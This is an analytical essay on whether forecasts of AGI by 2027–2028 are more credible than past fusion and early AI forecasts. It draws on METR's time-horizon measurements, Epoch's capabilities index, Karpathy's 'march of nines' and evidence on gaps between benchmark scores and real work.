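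Helion has set the most ambitious dates and has the clearest delays. It said in 2021 that its Polaris prototype could generate more electricity than it consumed by 2024, but has since reduced the goal to showing that fusion can produce some electricity, according to Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*. In February 2026 its chief executive told Fortune (2026) that its first power plant was on schedule to supply the grid in 2028. That summer another executive said that "in no universe" would the plant reach full power in 2028. The target for full power is now the end of 2030, according to Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026). Neuhauser also cites two plasma physicists who published doubts that Helion's approach can work at all, which the company disputes.

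These promises resemble Musk's more than ERDA's because they come from companies raising money. Helion's best-known backer is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Investors put a record $3.8 billion into fusion start-ups in the first eight months of 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026), even though no fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility uses.

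### Early AI forecasts and the AI winters

AI's own history of missed forecasts is more relevant to the question than fusion's. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In the 1960s Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

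Disappointment led to two AI winters, periods when funding and interest collapsed. The first came in the mid-1970s, after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review for the British government and the US military cut its support. The second began in the late 1980s, when companies lost interest in expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with specialists.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, warned of the second AI winter before it came. At a conference panel in 1984, he described a worst case in which start-ups failed, governments withdrew funding and "autonomous vehicles fail to roll". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, revisits this warning and treats the missed self-driving dates of 2020 as the latest turn of the same cycle. Mitchell blames several recurring mistakes, including the assumption that any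 success on a narrow task is a first step toward general intelligence, when it may be a step toward something else. For example, programs that play superb chess turned out to help very little in building programs that can hold a conversation.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) is the best-known study of earlier AI forecasts. They collected 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years away, whatever decade they were made in. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts' and like predictions that had already failed.

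Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, noticed that the public dataset did not separate experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and they agreed with the correction. People still cite the finding as evidence that AI researchers know no more than the public about timelines, but the study doesn't support that. The clustering of predictions around 20 years still stands, though it may partly reflect that people who expect AI only in the distant future have little reason to announce it.

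### Forecasts that were too slow

Since 2021, the forecasts that are easiest to score have mostly been too low rather than too high. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, reported predictions he had commissioned from professional forecasters. They expected the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to rise from about 7% to 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. It reached 50% in June 2022. Their predictions were also too low for a broad test of academic knowledge (57% predicted, 68% achieved), but slightly too high for a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them (70% predicted, 67% achieved).

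A larger exercise in 2022 gave similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. It happened in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The participants expected green hydrogen to get cheaper much faster than it did, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Paul Christiano, who had been too optimistic about self-driving cars, put the chance of olympiad gold by 2025 at 8%.

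Research mathematics has since moved even faster. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. He or she counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. People who in 2022 expected AI to struggle with high-school contests into the 2030s are very unlikely to have expected this by 2026.

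### One class of forecasts or two?

It makes more sense to separate AI forecasts by what they predicted than to treat them as a single class, because the early ones predicted progress that was far too fast and the recent ones mostly predicted progress that was too slow. Simon and Minsky predicted the arrival of human-level AI, without a working method or a measure of how far away it was. Steinhardt's forecasters predicted scores on particular tests, a year to a few years ahead, for systems that already existed.

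A forecast of AGI in 2027 or 2028 belongs partly to each class. It addresses Simon's question, but its methods are closer to those of Steinhardt's forecasters. The recent record is a good reason to expect AI to keep improving on measurable tasks at least as fast as forecasters predict, but a much weaker reason to think that success on those tasks amounts to AGI. Simon made that leap too, from programs that could prove theorems in logic to machines that could do any work. Generalizing from mathematics is especially risky because a computer can often check whether a proof is right, while many office tasks have no such test.

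The recent AGI forecasts break the old pattern in one respect, because the expected wait has shrunk instead of staying near 20 years. Kokotajlo's fell from about 50 years in 2018 to about three in 2026. A shrinking wait alone doesn't show that a forecast is reliable, since fusion's has also shrunk, from 45 years in the government's 1995 plan to the five or so that companies now promise. But most of fusion's change came from new people making the promises, whereas Kokotajlo revised his own forecast as AI systems passed tests sooner than most forecasters had expected.

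## Does the measured progress of language models set AGI forecasts apart?

Herbert Simon had no data to extrapolate from when he predicted that machines would soon do any work a human can do. Forecasters now have years of measurements of how fast language models improve. Defenders of short timelines say these measurements set their forecasts apart from the failed ones.

The earliest of these regularities are scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted unseen text. The error followed a power law, falling by about 11% with each tenfold increase in computing power. A company can therefore estimate how well a larger model will predict text before paying to train it. But nobody knows how low the error must go before a model can do a particular job, so nobody can work out a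 date for AGI from scaling laws alone. Tokamak designers had power laws too, though AI companies have been able to test theirs far more often.

Measures of what AI can do are more useful for forecasting. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many standard tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every AI together. In September 2026, Epoch calculated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, five points above the previous record, a gain that would take about four months at that rate.

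The index hides differences between subjects. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the OpenAI model 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The points also have no meaning outside the index, so nobody can say which score would amount to AGI.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses ability in a unit that people understand, the time a task takes a human. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

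1. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
2. Skilled professionals attempt them against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
3. Each AI attempts each task about six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task.
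5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the AI's 50% time horizon.

Write *p* for the chance of success, *t* for the length of the task and *h* for the 50% horizon. The curve is then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* log₂(*h* / *t*).

When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero, so *p* is 50%. The slope *β* sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

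A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AIs usually finish several times faster. The AI's even chance of success applies to tasks of that length overall, not to each one. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached four hours and 50 minutes that November. One of METR's researchers discusses the Opus 4.5 figure in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). By May 2026, an early Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes as the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure.

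METR then added much longer tasks and, in November, published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is now about a full working week and that the longest horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The doubling time averaged about seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

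Even people close to the data expected slower progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon of any model would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. In March, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

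The individual horizons are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had timed humans on only five of the 31 that took eight hours or more. The growth rate is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would change the doubling time by less than 10%. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because the long tasks would then be harder than their times suggest.

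Equal proportional increases in the horizon also don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that those taking humans two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon tenfold from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it tenfold again to five hours. This makes the trend weaker evidence of progress for the period when horizons were between two and 30 minutes. But every record since GPT-5 has been above that range, and the horizon has kept doubling at least as fast.

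### Driving on the same scale

In July 2025 METR applied its measure to other fields, including self-driving. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from existing benchmarks and, for cars, from data on Tesla's driver-assistance software:

| Domain | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, math contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
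| Operating a computer visually | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | not comparable | about 20 months |

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Tesla's self-driving software had an exponential trend too, so what sets language models apart is their rate of progress. Time horizons on software and reasoning tasks doubled between three and ten times as fast as those for self-driving.

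The Tesla figure is much rougher than the others. METR used drivers' reports, collected on a website, of how far their cars go between disengagements, when the human takes over. METR converted miles to minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If a car is equally likely to fail in every minute, its 50% horizon is the average time between failures multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A car that averaged 100 city miles between disengagements would drive for an average of 200 minutes between them, so its horizon would be about 139 minutes.

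The drivers who report these figures may use the software only where they expect it to work. METR was more concerned that Waymo, which is probably far ahead of Tesla, didn't publish the data needed for a comparison. The 20-month figure therefore covers only one company, whose approach is unusual. The data also predate Tesla's rapid expansion of driverless service in 2026.

The comparison also has a weakness on the language model side, because researchers tend to build benchmarks for skills that AI is about to acquire, which favors fields with fast progress. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in METR's data. A system with a long horizon in one field can also have little ability in others. METR's researchers repeat an observation that chess engines, which can do nothing but play chess, plausibly have horizons of years.

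### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, thinks AGI will develop the way self-driving cars have. In an October 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he recalled a Waymo demonstration drive around Palo Alto in about 2014 that went perfectly, and he thought then that the technology was very close. He now says that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine of reliability, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%, and so on) takes the same amount of work again. He calls this the "march of nines", and it's one reason he expected AI agents to need about a decade before they could work like employees.

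Needing the same amount of work for each additional nine of reliability is compatible with exponential progress, so it doesn't by itself count against extrapolating exponential trends. The numbers below illustrate this under two assumptions about how reliability relates to the time horizon.

If an AI is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For tasks much shorter than the horizon, making *h* ten times as long makes failure about ten times rarer. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% therefore takes about 3.3 doublings of the horizon. Under METR's curve, it takes about four. Each doubling adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, so the number of doublings is ln(11)/0.6, or 4.0.

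| Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Time per nine, constant failure rate | Time per nine, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13 months | 16 months |
| 7 months (average for 2019–2025) | 23 months | 28 months |
| 20 months (Tesla estimate) | 5.5 years | 6.7 years |

With a steady doubling time, every nine takes equally long, as Karpathy describes. Whether gaining the needed nines takes a few years or a few decades depends on the rate. Karpathy guessed from memory that the Tesla team gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. That suggests something in between, and the 5.5 years in the table may be too long.

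Even at the faster rates, requiring high reliability adds a substantial delay. An AI with a 40-hour horizon completes half of all week-long tasks. To complete 99% of them, it would need six to eight more doublings, which would take two to two and a half years at four months each. Reaching 99.9% would take more than another year. If AGI requires that much reliability on week-long work, forecasts of 2027 look too early unless progress accelerates further.

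Nobody has tested these curves at such high success rates. For the same 40-hour AI, the constant failure rate implies 99.9% success on tasks of about three and a half minutes, while METR's curve implies less than one minute. METR doesn't report even a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects the trend at 99% to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other, but this expectation is also an extrapolation.

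### When errors can be caught

Many jobs can tolerate a less reliable worker than driving can, because someone can catch a mistake before it does harm. Paul Christiano made this point after losing his bets. Suppose an AI gets 90% of tasks right, a test catches nine out of ten of its failures, and the AI retries the tasks it is caught failing. If each attempt is independent, checking cuts the share of finished work that is wrong from 10% to about 1.1%, without any improvement in the AI.

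However, repeated attempts at a task often aren't independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so trying again wouldn't have helped with those. An employer could still learn which kinds of task the AI handles and give it only those, whereas a taxi company can't as easily limit what its self-driving cars encounter in the street.

Karpathy doubts that software tolerates mistakes so well. A coding mistake can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible damage "almost unbounded". Patel added that an AI writing code constantly would produce seven years' worth of a human's output in far less time, so even rare mistakes would happen often.

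Patel also suggested that much of the delay in self-driving cars came from having to teach them basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. On this view, moving AI into a new job is like moving a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy was only partly persuaded, because the models still had many gaps. But he agreed that digital products spread more easily than cars, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

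### Benchmarks and real work

Companies can easily train AI on tasks that a computer can score automatically, so METR expects benchmarks to be easier for AI than real work in the same field. In 2025 its researchers didn't know whether the gap was a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. If it was a constant factor, AI would reach a given level on real work later but improve just as fast.

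Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work is large and growing. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI's performance on their own staff's work. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizon for the best model available on September 1 was 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes.

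A constant 33-fold gap would equal five doublings, or about 18 months at the recent pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, which would be far more damaging to short timelines than a constant gap. But four months is a short period, and critics have suggested that some of the internal tasks were impossible. That would matter a great deal at the 80% level, because an AI can't reach it at any length if more than a fifth of the tasks have no solution.

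In November METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are especially relevant to AGI forecasts that depend on AI taking over AI research, because there is no quick, automatic way to test a choice of research direction.

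Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make this distinction central in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think changes in people and organizations will determine how quickly it has effects. This resembles Rodney Brooks's point about slow deployment, and a laboratory could still build AGI soon if it were true. The gap in performance is the stronger objection to early dates, because an AI that lacks judgment isn't AGI even inside the laboratory.

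### Could the trend stall?

Fusion's main measure of progress doubled steadily for decades and then stalled when the next machine became too expensive. AI also depends on expensive equipment, but companies are still building it. Patel described a build-out that would multiply the world's AI computing power by ten within a year or two of late 2025. If investment fell sharply, AI's measured progress would probably slow.

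Progress might continue even then if AI does enough of the research itself. The best evidence for this is METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its old rate. Cotra calculated that doubling the rate would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, because they account for only part of AI progress and computing power accounts for the rest. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, so if labor and experiments matter equally, labor must become four to nine times as productive. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12.

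The same reasoning shows how the acceleration could fade, because as ideas become harder to find, AI's help must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speedup. But shortages could still slow progress later, and some improvements may appear only in larger models. Davidson notes that METR saw no foreseeable bottlenecks. Outsiders can't examine the basis for that judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).
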